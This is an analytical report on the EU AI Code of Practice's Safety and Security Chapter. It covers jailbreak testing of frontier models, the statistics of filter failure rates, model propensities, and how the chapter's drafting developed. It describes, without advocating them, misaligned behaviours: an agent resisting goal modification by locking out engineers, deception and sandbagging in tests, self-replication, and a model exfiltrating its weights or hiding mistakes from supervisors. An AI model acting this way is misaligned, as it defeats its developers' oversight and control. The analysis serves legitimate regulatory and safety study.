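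This omission matters for the models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test and FAR.AI may have tested the updated version. AISI could not confirm that the updates worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Under Appendix 3.3, a provider in that position would still have to show that the safeguards it deployed work as planned.

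### What a clean test record proves

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 attacks, but real attackers may make many more attempts.

Suppose the invented provider's filter lets through one disguised request in 10,000, so each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001 and fails with probability 1 − p = 0.9999. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The average number of successes is one, but some series of 10,000 attempts contain several and others none.

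| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one success if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | 9.5% |

A filter that is robust enough for a model that attracts 100 attempts to bypass it could be inadequate for one that attracts 100,000. The total across all attackers matters, since fifty people who make 200 attempts each make 10,000 together. If one leaked answer could contribute to a catastrophe, and the provider wants at most a 1% chance of any leak over 10,000 attempts, it needs a filter that fails about once in a million attempts.

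Proving such a low rate is hard because it takes many attempts. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). A provider would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million for one in a million.

Timm and colleagues use the same rule to estimate the minimum cost for the models that resisted every attack. None of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, which means that up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations might work. Since their building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain undetected. The real number is probably much smaller, because the expert's 500 combinations also failed, but the test alone cannot show that it is zero.

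### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the mitigations. It gives no figure. The provider has to choose a margin appropriate to the risk and set out the details in its Model Report.

Suppose the invented provider accepts at most a 10% chance per year that anyone gets a dangerous answer past the filter. Its testers have made 30,000 varied attempts without success, and it expects about 1,000 real attempts a year. It should use the upper limit for p, 1 in 10,000, because the failed attempts don't show that p is zero. This gives a yearly risk of 9.5%, just under the 10% it accepts.

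The provider then has to consider how the estimate could be wrong. Real attackers might succeed ten times as often as its testers, a smaller gap than FAR.AI found between the expert and the random search. In that case p is 1 in 1,000 and the yearly risk is 63%. The risk is the same if the testers were right about p but the model attracts ten times as many attempts as expected. The model may also become more capable after release, for instance when the provider connects it to new tools, so that each leaked answer does more harm. Allowing for any one of these possibilities puts the risk above the provider's limit.

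More testing could help, but to allow for attackers ten times as successful as its testers, the provider would need roughly 300,000 test attempts without a successful attack. Changing the other parts of the calculation may be more practical. Suspending an account after ten blocked requests would force an attacker to open 1,000 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Removing dangerous material from the training data would make each leaked answer less useful. If neither is enough, the provider can restrict the release to vetted users. A provider that publishes the model's weights has fewer options.

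### When attempts are not independent

Because real attempts influence each other, the formula can err in both directions.

Treating attempts as independent overstates the danger if most of them are alike. Ten thousand slight rewordings of one idea may amount to only a handful of different attempts. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring the overlap between two attacks, which is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding any that every attack uses. If ten successful jailbreaks are all variations on one technique, they count as little more than one. The same correction matters for testing, because a provider that ran 30,000 attempts without a successful jailbreak has not shown that p is below 1 in 10,000 if most of those attempts were near-copies.

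The formula understates the danger if attackers learn from each response, because p then rises with every attempt. It no longer applies once someone finds a universal jailbreak. Suppose a person needs 20 different answers to complete a dangerous project. If each request had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, someone who made 10,000 requests would expect to get one answer and would have practically no chance of getting all 20. With a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests, they could expect to have all 20 after about 27 requests. They could also share the method with others. A provider that measures only the share of individual requests that get through could miss this risk.

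Layers of protection raise the same problem. If the model's refusals and the filter each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the same attacks get past both, the rate stays at one in 100. So a provider cannot multiply the failure rates of its layers without testing them together.

Average scores can hide weak spots too. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on harmful requests in several wordings and simulated settings. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only the worst response to each request than when they averaged all responses. An attacker who can retry can look for the worst response, so the average overstates how well a safeguard holds up against repeated attempts.

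### A possible yardstick for "sufficiently"

The chapter sets no pass mark, and specialists have not agreed on one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

FAR.AI has proposed a baseline called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discoverable combination of the listed techniques can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with publicly known defences that other companies already use. These include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal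 signals as well as its inputs and outputs.

The Minimal Standard has no legal force under the chapter, but it helps show whether a safeguard is "appropriate", which the chapter defines by reference to best practice and the state of the art. If a model fails the standard and its provider accepted the risk because of the safeguard that failed, the provider would struggle to call that safeguard appropriate when its competitors already run defences that stop the same attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is appropriate, because Version 1.0 excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses and does not cover harmful manipulation or loss of control, two of the four risks that every Signatory must assess.

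## What are model propensities, and which duties refer to them?

The chapter deals with a model's own conduct mainly through a list of "model propensities" in Appendix 1.3.2. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies" of a model to behave in certain ways. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, cite the Code as one reason to measure such tendencies, because a system's capabilities are not enough to predict its behaviour. For example, a model that can write a very convincing lie might almost never tell one, while a weaker model might lie often and badly.

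### The ten propensities

Appendix 1.3.2 has ten entries. The list is open-ended, so a provider may have to consider other tendencies. The table groups the entries by subject and gives an invented example of each.

| Propensity | Invented example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list, the model deletes patients from it | Goals |
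| Misalignment with human values | The model sorts employees by religion because a manager asked it to | Goals |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | An agent changes its settings so that engineers cannot give it a new task | Goals |
| Hallucination, misinformation or obscuring sources | The model invents a court ruling | Dependable performance |
| Lack of performance reliability | The model calculates a dose correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday | Dependable performance |
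| Using capabilities in harmful ways | The model frightens a user into following its advice | Treatment of people |
| Discriminatory bias | The model ranks equally qualified applicants by surname | Treatment of people |
| Lawlessness | An agent sends customers' data to an advertiser without their consent | Treatment of people |
| "Colluding" with other AI | Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high together | Dealings with other AI |
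| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | Two trading agents react to each other's orders and cause a crash | Dealings with other AI |

The chapter lists misalignment with intent and misalignment with values separately because a model can have one without the other. The model that sorts employees by religion does what its user wants, unlike the model that deletes patients, but it is still misaligned with values. The chapter does not specify whose intent counts when a developer, a business customer and a user want different things.

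"Goal-pursuing" is the hardest entry to interpret, since even an agent that books a flight is pursuing a goal. The glossary does not define the term, and the word "harmful" applies only to resistance to goal modification. Under one of the recitals, Signatories who are in doubt interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that approach, the term would cover an agent that harms a power grid while pursuing a goal, but not one that books a flight.

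Resistance to goal modification also shows why stable goals are not always desirable. The agent that locks out its engineers has very stable goals, but its developers no longer intend them. Stability of objectives here means keeping to the goal the developers currently intend, even if they changed it recently.

"Lack of performance reliability" is the entry closest to a lack of robustness to distribution shift. A model that handles typed complaints well and transcribed telephone calls badly is unreliable even if nobody is attacking it. But the chapter does not define reliability, so the entry could equally cover a model that answers the same question differently each time.

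The entry on lawlessness covers models that act without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for a similar tendency. The benchmark gives an agent harmless requests that it can carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity. Nobody asks the agent to break the law, so any violation comes from its choice of method.

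The appendix treats these propensities as potential sources of systemic risk, but the resulting risk must still meet the Act's definition, which ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that large-scale hallucination and discrimination can cause widespread disruption whichever model they come from. Under the Act's definition, a provider might find that its model discriminates and still conclude that this poses no systemic risk, because much weaker models discriminate in the same way.

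The chapter lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" in Appendix 1.3.3, which covers affordances and other sources of risk, rather than among the ten propensities. Other items in that appendix include the model's access to tools and the number of its users. The chapter therefore separates how a model tends to behave from how easily an outsider can remove its protections. But the two can affect each other, because an outsider who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals also changes what it tends to do.

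### Which duties mention propensities

The appendix lists sources of risk but does not itself impose duties. The duties are in the Measures, which vary in how firmly they commit a Signatory to consider propensities.

| Part of the chapter | How propensities come in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (Measure 2.1) | The Signatory analyses the characteristics of possible risks, such as their sources, and the appendix lists propensities among those sources | Required in effect |
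| Model evaluation (Measure 3.2) | Evaluations assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" | Required where the risk depends on them |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | The Signatory gathers information on the same four subjects, again joined by "and/or" | Required where the risk depends on them |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | The Signatory may add propensities to tiers based on capabilities | Optional |
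| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | One example is removing training data that might produce undesirable propensities | Illustrative |
| Description of the model (Measure 7.1) | The Model Report describes the model's propensities at a high level | Required |
| Future models (Measure 7.3) | The Model Report outlines how later models may differ in capabilities and propensities | Required |
| Updates (Measures 1.3 and 7.6) | A material change in propensities is an example of a reason to reassess the Framework or update the Model Report | An example, but the duty to update is binding |

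Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory must analyse possible risks beyond the four specified ones. The appendix gives propensities the same standing as capabilities, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions only capabilities and how they are likely to show up in use when it summarises this analysis. A provider could hardly identify a model's risks without asking where they might come from, even though the Measure introduces sources with "such as", as an example of what to analyse.

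Measure 3.2 gives a provider more discretion, because its "and/or", taken alone, would allow an evaluation to cover only capabilities. But the Measure limits this choice by also requiring methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk. A test of what the model knows may be enough if the risk is that a terrorist will use it to make a weapon, because the terrorist supplies the intention. But if the risk is that an agent will copy itself to another server, testing whether it can do so does not show whether it would, and omitting propensities would be hard to call appropriate. Capability tests alone also could not satisfy the Measure's requirement of open-ended testing.

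Appendix 3.2, the rule on elicitation, also refers to propensities, but its aim of drawing out a model's full range suits capabilities better. For a capability, the full range means the model's best performance. For a propensity, it would mean the most extreme behaviour that testers can provoke, which does not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A provider needs to know both, and the requirement to match the expected setting of use helps with estimating the frequency.

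Measure 7.1, on the Model Report, joins capabilities and propensities with a plain "and", so every Signatory must describe its model's propensities to the AI Office. The description can be short, and the Measure does not require the propensities themselves to be good.

A "similarly safe or safer" model needs no independent external evaluation, and the rules for qualifying are less demanding about propensities than about capabilities. The model must score no higher than an already assessed model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The rules require no benchmarks for propensities. It is enough that the provider knows of no difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially and has no other reason to think the risk is higher. A provider that never compared the two models' propensities would know of no difference. The required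 allowance for uncertainty should prevent it from relying on this ignorance, but the chapter does not specify how large the allowance must be.

### Loss of control

Of the four specified risks, loss of control depends most on propensities. Appendix 1.4 defines it as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without anyone intending harm. The other three are defined by what a model could enable, such as a chemical attack, a large-scale cyber-attack or the manipulation of voters. They mostly involve someone using a model to do harm deliberately, although the entry on weapons also covers accidents.

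The definition also lists possible sources of these risks. Misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking come from the list of propensities. Self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement and autonomously creating AI systems correspond to entries in the list of capabilities. Deception belongs to both lists, since the chapter treats the ability to deceive as a capability and the use of that ability as a propensity. The glossary's definition of deception also covers sandbagging during tests.

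The propensity list qualifies resistance to goal modification with the word "harmful", but that word is missing here. This makes sense, because a model that prevents its developers from modifying it already fits the definition, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

Hallucination and unreliable performance are also missing. All the named causes involve unwanted aims or an ability to act beyond human control, so the drafters probably meant something more serious than ordinary mistakes. But a provider could argue that people cannot "reliably direct" a model that misreads every tenth instruction, and the phrase "may emerge from" leaves room for causes that the definition does not name.

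*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This definition would include a system that is merely erratic, but the review covers only systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from. It also excludes passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that supervising them becomes impractical. The Safety and Security Chapter's definition could cover the passive kind, since it depends on what people can no longer do. But the chapter's list of causes gives providers little help with it, because every item describes the model rather than the people who rely on it.

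### Why the tiers depend on capabilities

Measure 4.1 requires the risk tiers for each specified risk to be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and allows them to "additionally incorporate model propensities". For other risks, a Signatory may choose different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so it could judge the risk of discrimination entirely by how biased the model is. It may not judge loss of control, a specified risk, by propensities alone, even though the definition of that risk relies heavily on them.

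Suppose a provider defines its highest tier for loss of control by a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. The provider's current model cannot do this. After further training, a new version still cannot, but it has begun to hide its mistakes from the people supervising it. Both versions fall into the same tier, even though the new one is harder to control.

There are three reasons to begin with capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to them. They also limit the harm a model can do, because a model that cannot copy itself will not do so, whatever its propensities. And capability test results carry over from one setting to another more easily than propensity results, which may change with the wording of a prompt. But once a model can do something dangerous, the remaining risk depends on who uses it, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards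 work.

When a Signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must consider more than the tiers, including at least the information from its risk identification and analysis. If its evaluations have shown that the new version hides mistakes, it cannot leave this out merely because the tiers don't cover it. But the Signatory has no threshold set in advance for this kind of evidence, so it lacks the discipline that CSET valued in fixed criteria.

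A public dashboard of model risk by Emmerson and colleagues shows how behaviour and capability could be combined in one measure. It calculates a score as s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is a model's safety score on tests of its behaviour, c is its general capability, and w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the user gives to capability. A higher result means less risk. For example, if two models have a capability of 60, the first might have a safety score of 90 and the second 30. When only capability counts (w = 1), both score 40. When behaviour counts equally (w = 0.5), the first scores 60 and the second about 35.

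*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the Commission's research service, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. Measure 4.1 allows propensities in addition to capabilities, so a Signatory could adopt a similar framework. Any tier defined this way would have to be measurable, and some propensities are harder to measure than others.

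### How well can evaluators measure propensities?

Capability tests usually assume that more is better, which does not suit tendencies that can be harmful in either direction. A model that is too cautious refuses to help with a school chemistry project, and one that is not cautious enough helps with a bomb. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore describes a model as likely to succeed when its propensity lies within an "ideal band". The researchers used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than either did alone. This is good evidence that at least some tendencies are measurable, although the researchers induced them deliberately and did not look for tendencies that had arisen in training.

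Romero and colleagues use the same approach to test 28 propensities, scored from −3 to +3. Each question has a range of scores for which the preferred answer is correct. They drew the propensities from research on psychology and human behaviour, not from Appendix 1.3.2. A few come close to the chapter's list, such as the need for power and the tendency to answer as an expert without being one, but none of the tests covers resistance to goal modification. The tests are at an early stage. A second language model judged the range for 8,374 questions without seeing the intended one. It matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one point at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues note that this checks the labels on the questions and does not measure any model's propensities.

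Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence on autonomous replication was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against it. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the ratings may understate what newer models do.

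None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity, so their results were a weak guide to behaviour in real use. This is a problem for Signatories because Appendix 3.1 requires external validity for the evaluations in a full risk cycle. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never reach a high level for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test could cause the harm it is meant to detect. The glossary's standard is somewhat less strict than their rating scale. A provider may demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world and by using varied test environments.

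Ordinary public benchmarks are much further from what the chapter needs. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of their questions test the chapter's capabilities and propensities. It covered 194,955 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and five older benchmarks, chosen from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers compared these labels with those of three language models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the whole collection. Its agreement score with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

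| Propensity, as grouped by Prandi and colleagues | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 | 0.2% |
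| Goal-pursuing, resistance or power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Colluding with other AI | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels. The table has nine propensities because Prandi and colleagues combined the two kinds of misalignment, which the final text lists separately. They also used 13 capabilities, while the final text has 14. Three of the capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research.

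The large numbers at the top are less reassuring than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, and the method counts any wrong answer to them as a hallucination. But a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks the knowledge, which is a limit on its capability, whereas the propensity is to invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look doubtful. The language model marked 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of hallucination and exactly the same number as tests of harmful use, which is surprising for exam questions written by experts.

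Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions relevant to loss of control, or 0.4% of the collection, but even that figure overstates the coverage. All but 31 of these questions concern misalignment, and they found that most of those 813 test knowledge of ethical theories. A model that can explain Kant's views on lying may still lie.

Prandi and colleagues found that a provider could not satisfy the chapter with the common public benchmarks alone. These figures do not show that companies fail to test for loss of control, because the study left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that companies commission from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Question-and-answer tests would also be a poor way to study power-seeking, because it can be observed only when a model is able to act.

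Emmerson and colleagues call *Bench-2-CoP* the most closely related earlier work, but they did not repeat its count of questions for each capability and propensity. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and grouped them under the four specified risks. Their simulated settings included documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task. On their dashboard, companies' scores for loss of control ranged from 25.2 out of 100 for Mistral to 75.4 for Anthropic. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of the rewritten items still tested the original harm, so some scores may partly measure something other than that harm.

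## Where did the wording come from?

The drafters took some of the chapter's vocabulary from the AI Act and worked out the rest over three public drafts and a final round of revision. The Act uses "robustness" mostly for problems that involve no attacker, but Measure 5.1 uses "robust" to mean resistant to attack.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

The Act's main rules on robustness are in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4) links robustness to resilience against "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve it.

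Article 15(5) treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter. A system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks listed in the article include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk system to read X-rays. Article 15(4) applies if the system starts to miss fractures because an ageing scanner produces blurred images. Article 15(5) applies if a fraudster alters a few pixels so that the system reports a fracture that isn't there.

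Machine-learning researchers tend to call both problems robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches robustness in Article 15(4) to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and cybersecurity in Article 15(5) to adversarial robustness. On this reading, the phrase "robust under adversarial pressure" in Measure 5.1 follows the researchers' usage and describes what Article 15 mostly calls cybersecurity.

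The match is imperfect because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a paying customer, who has permission to use the model but not for that purpose, and it is doubtful whether such a person is an "unauthorised third party". The Act is also not entirely consistent. Recital 27, which summarises the ethical principles behind the Act, includes resistance to people who try to alter a system's use under "technical robustness and safety".

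The Act has no equivalent of Article 15(4) for general-purpose models. The duties in Article 55, which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes in full, include adversarial testing and cybersecurity but not robustness. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things cybersecurity protection for these models should take into account. Jailbreaks circumvent safety measures, so the Act again treats them as a cybersecurity matter, whereas the chapter covers them under robustness.

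The drafters instead separated safety mitigations from security mitigations. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the legal sources for each Commitment. It cites Recital 115 for security mitigations, which protect a model's weights from theft, but not for safety mitigations. Since the drafters used "security" for protection against theft, they would have needed another word for a filter that withstands jailbreaks, and "robust" was the usual term in research. This explanation fits the text, but the drafters did not give it themselves.

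Article 15(4) would be a weak basis for the AI Office to argue that "robust" in Measure 5.1 still covers ordinary faults, and that Signatories must therefore guard against them. The chairs gave this argument some support when they wrote, in the opening statement of every draft, that the Code's terms refer to identical terms in the Act unless context or a definition indicates otherwise. But the words "under adversarial pressure" clearly indicate otherwise. The Act's list of definitions also has no entry for robustness that the Code could have borrowed. And Article 15 regulates AI systems, while a recital of the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits the chapter to providers of models.

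Recital 110 of the AI Act describes the kinds of systemic risk that legislators had in mind, including both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty. Still, this one shows that the Act counts a model's unwanted conduct as a possible systemic risk even if nobody is attacking the model. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their cause.

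The same recital lists factors that influence systemic risk, including model reliability, model security, release and distribution strategies, and "the potential to remove guardrails". The first draft's list of risk sources repeated several of these phrases almost unchanged.

### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs published their first draft in November 2024. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025, and reports that around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and provider workshops. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336 responses.

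One working group handled risk assessment, which includes the list of propensities, and another handled technical mitigation. The groups collaborated closely, but this split may be one reason the two parts of the chapter describe a model's failures in such different terms.

| Subject | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
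|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety mitigations | Proportional to the risk | Proportional and state-of-the-art | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
| Robustness of mitigations | No requirement | No requirement | Providers consider it when they analyse risks | Mitigations must have it |
| Example mitigations | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
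| Entries in the list of propensities | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Reliability | "Lack of reliability and security" | Unchanged | "Lack of performance reliability" | Unchanged |
| Goal modification | "Resistance to goal modification" | Unchanged | "Harmful resistance to goal modification" | Unchanged |
| Risk of losing control | "Loss of Control" | "Loss of human oversight" | "Loss of control" | Unchanged |
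| Guardrails | "Potential to remove guardrails" | Unchanged | "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" | Unchanged |

The second and third drafts include notes from the chairs explaining what they changed. Many of the notes cite "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, so a reader cannot tell whether a company or a campaign group asked for a change. The notes end in March 2025, so they don't explain the changes made in the last round.

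Some respondents published their comments. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (2025) objected to the principle that the Code's duties should take account of a provider's size, arguing that the scale of the harm matters instead. Applied to safeguards, her argument would mean that a small company's filter has to be as strong as a large company's if a failure would do equal damage. She also rejected the assumption that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, because she expected AI development to become less centralised. Neither objection explains the changes in the table.

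### How robustness reached the mitigation clause

Under the first draft, a Signatory would have had to describe in its Framework which safety mitigations it would use, in proportion to the risk. These could be changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, or tools for other people. The Signatory would also have had to report how effective its mitigations were and what limitations they had. The clause on safety mitigations did not mention attackers.

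Some respondents wanted to know which mitigations the Code required. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs responded with six examples that Signatories were only "encouraged to consider". They argued that few solutions were known to work and that a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. Measure 5.1 still uses the "outcome-based approach" they preferred, in which providers choose mitigations that match the risk.

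The drafters first asked about the robustness of mitigations in the third draft, in March 2025. Its Commitment on risk analysis would have had Signatories consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of any mitigations they used. This was broader than the final wording because it did not mention attackers, so it could have covered a filter that fails when users write in an unfamiliar dialect. It was also weaker, because Signatories would only have had to consider robustness. The draft's two Measures on choosing safety mitigations contained neither "robust" nor "adversarial pressure".

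Both features changed in the last round of drafting before July. The mitigation clause now required the mitigations themselves to be robust, but only "under adversarial pressure". The general reference to robustness disappeared, and in the recital on assessing mitigations, the final *Safety and Security Chapter* refers only to their "effectiveness".

The drafts include no reason for this change, and two explanations fit it. The drafters may have narrowed the term deliberately, because resistance to attack is easier to test than robustness in general and Article 55 already requires adversarial testing. Or the general wording may have been lost in editing, since the drafters also cut the number of safety and security Commitments from 16 to 10. The first explanation accounts better for the new words. But even if it is right, it shows only that the drafters wanted an express rule about attacks,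 not that they considered other failures of a mitigation acceptable, particularly as "appropriate" replaced "state-of-the-art" in the same clause and has a wider meaning.

The drafters were aware of those other failures. One principle at the front of all three drafts was that measures might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks, with misalignment given as an example of an unintentional risk. The same page of the third draft contains a principle that the Code's own Measures should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention". Misspecification means that a rule is badly designed for its purpose, which can happen without anyone trying to get round it. So the drafters used "robust" to cover unintentional failures as well as evasion, at least when writing about rules.

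They also had a broader idea of an adversary than the two examples in Measure 5.1 suggest. The third draft's Commitment on security referred to adversaries "including insider threats from humans or AI systems". One of its Measures would have required providers to guard against a model that tried to copy its own weights out of storage or sabotage the company's work. The chairs said they added this to account for "rogue internal deployment", in which a model that a company uses internally acts against the company.

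A regulator could use this history to argue that pressure on a filter can come from the model behind it. The argument would not be conclusive, because the passage was about security and both of the chapter's examples of adversarial pressure are attacks by people.

The drafts also help explain why "sufficiently" has no number attached. The second draft proposed "key performance indicators", many of them numerical targets. One would have required providers to compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100% of the risks they had identified. The Commitment on safety mitigations had no indicators, so even this draft set no maximum share of successful jailbreaks. In March, the chairs removed the indicators. Their usual reason was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could hit the target without achieving its purpose. A fixed jailbreak rate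 would have had the same weakness, because a provider could meet it by testing with weak attacks.

### How the list of propensities changed

The first draft listed seven "dangerous model propensities", including misalignment, a tendency to deceive and resistance to goal modification. In December, the drafters dropped "dangerous" from the heading and added lawlessness and conflict with other AI systems to the list. The entry on misalignment first referred to human intent "and/or" values. The drafters changed this to "and" in December, which could have suggested that the entry applied only to models misaligned with both. They changed it to "or" in March and finally split the entry in two.

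The entry "lack of reliability and security" combined two problems that Article 15 treats separately. The third draft kept "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity and put "lack of infrastructure security" among the affordances and contextual factors, beside the entries on theft of the model and removal of its guardrails.

In their note, the chairs say only that they "refined" the section on sources of risk. They probably made the change because insecurity is not a behavioural tendency. The change separated the model's own performance more clearly from its exposure to attackers. The new phrase does not refer to objectives, and a model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would not obviously lack "performance reliability".

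**Goal modification.** In March, the drafters added "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification", again with no specific explanation. The word makes sense because resistance is sometimes desirable. For example, a provider might train a model so that an outsider cannot easily retrain it to help with bomb-making. Under the earlier wording, this resistance would have counted as a possible source of risk, even though safeguard robustness requires it. With the new word, the entry covers a model that resists its legitimate developers but not one that only resists an attacker. "Harmful" may also have made up for the loss of "dangerous" from the heading, which had qualified every entry in the list.

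The phrase "potential to remove guardrails" came almost word for word from recital 110. It could include a customer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on harmless data. The March wording, "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", covers only deliberate removal. The chairs gave no reason for the change beyond their general note on refinement. The change came one round before "adversarial pressure" appeared in the mitigation clause, so the drafters had begun to describe failed safeguards as the work of attackers before they wrote the final Measure 5.1.

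The third draft, published in March, dropped another entry on failures without an attacker. The second draft had listed "model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures" among the contextual factors. The closest entry in the third draft was "inadequate use of model", such as using a model for tasks that do not match its capabilities or propensities. This change shifted the emphasis from the model's shortcomings to how people choose to use it.

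"Loss of control" is the only label whose history the chairs partly explained. In December they changed it to "Loss of human oversight" without giving a reason, and in March they changed it back because stakeholders said the original was clearer. The labels suggest different problems. A company may be unable to stop a model even while watching its every step, and it can lose oversight of a well-behaved model simply because nobody reads the logs.

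The description of the risk changed more than its name. In November it was a single line about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. By March it listed relevant capabilities and propensities, including those related to "alignment with human intent or values", and also named technical failures, intentional modifications and attempts to bypass safeguards as possible causes of loss of control. The final text names only features of models as causes, so a provider that wants to leave technical failures out of its analysis has a somewhat better argument than it would have had in March.

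### How the duties attached to propensities changed

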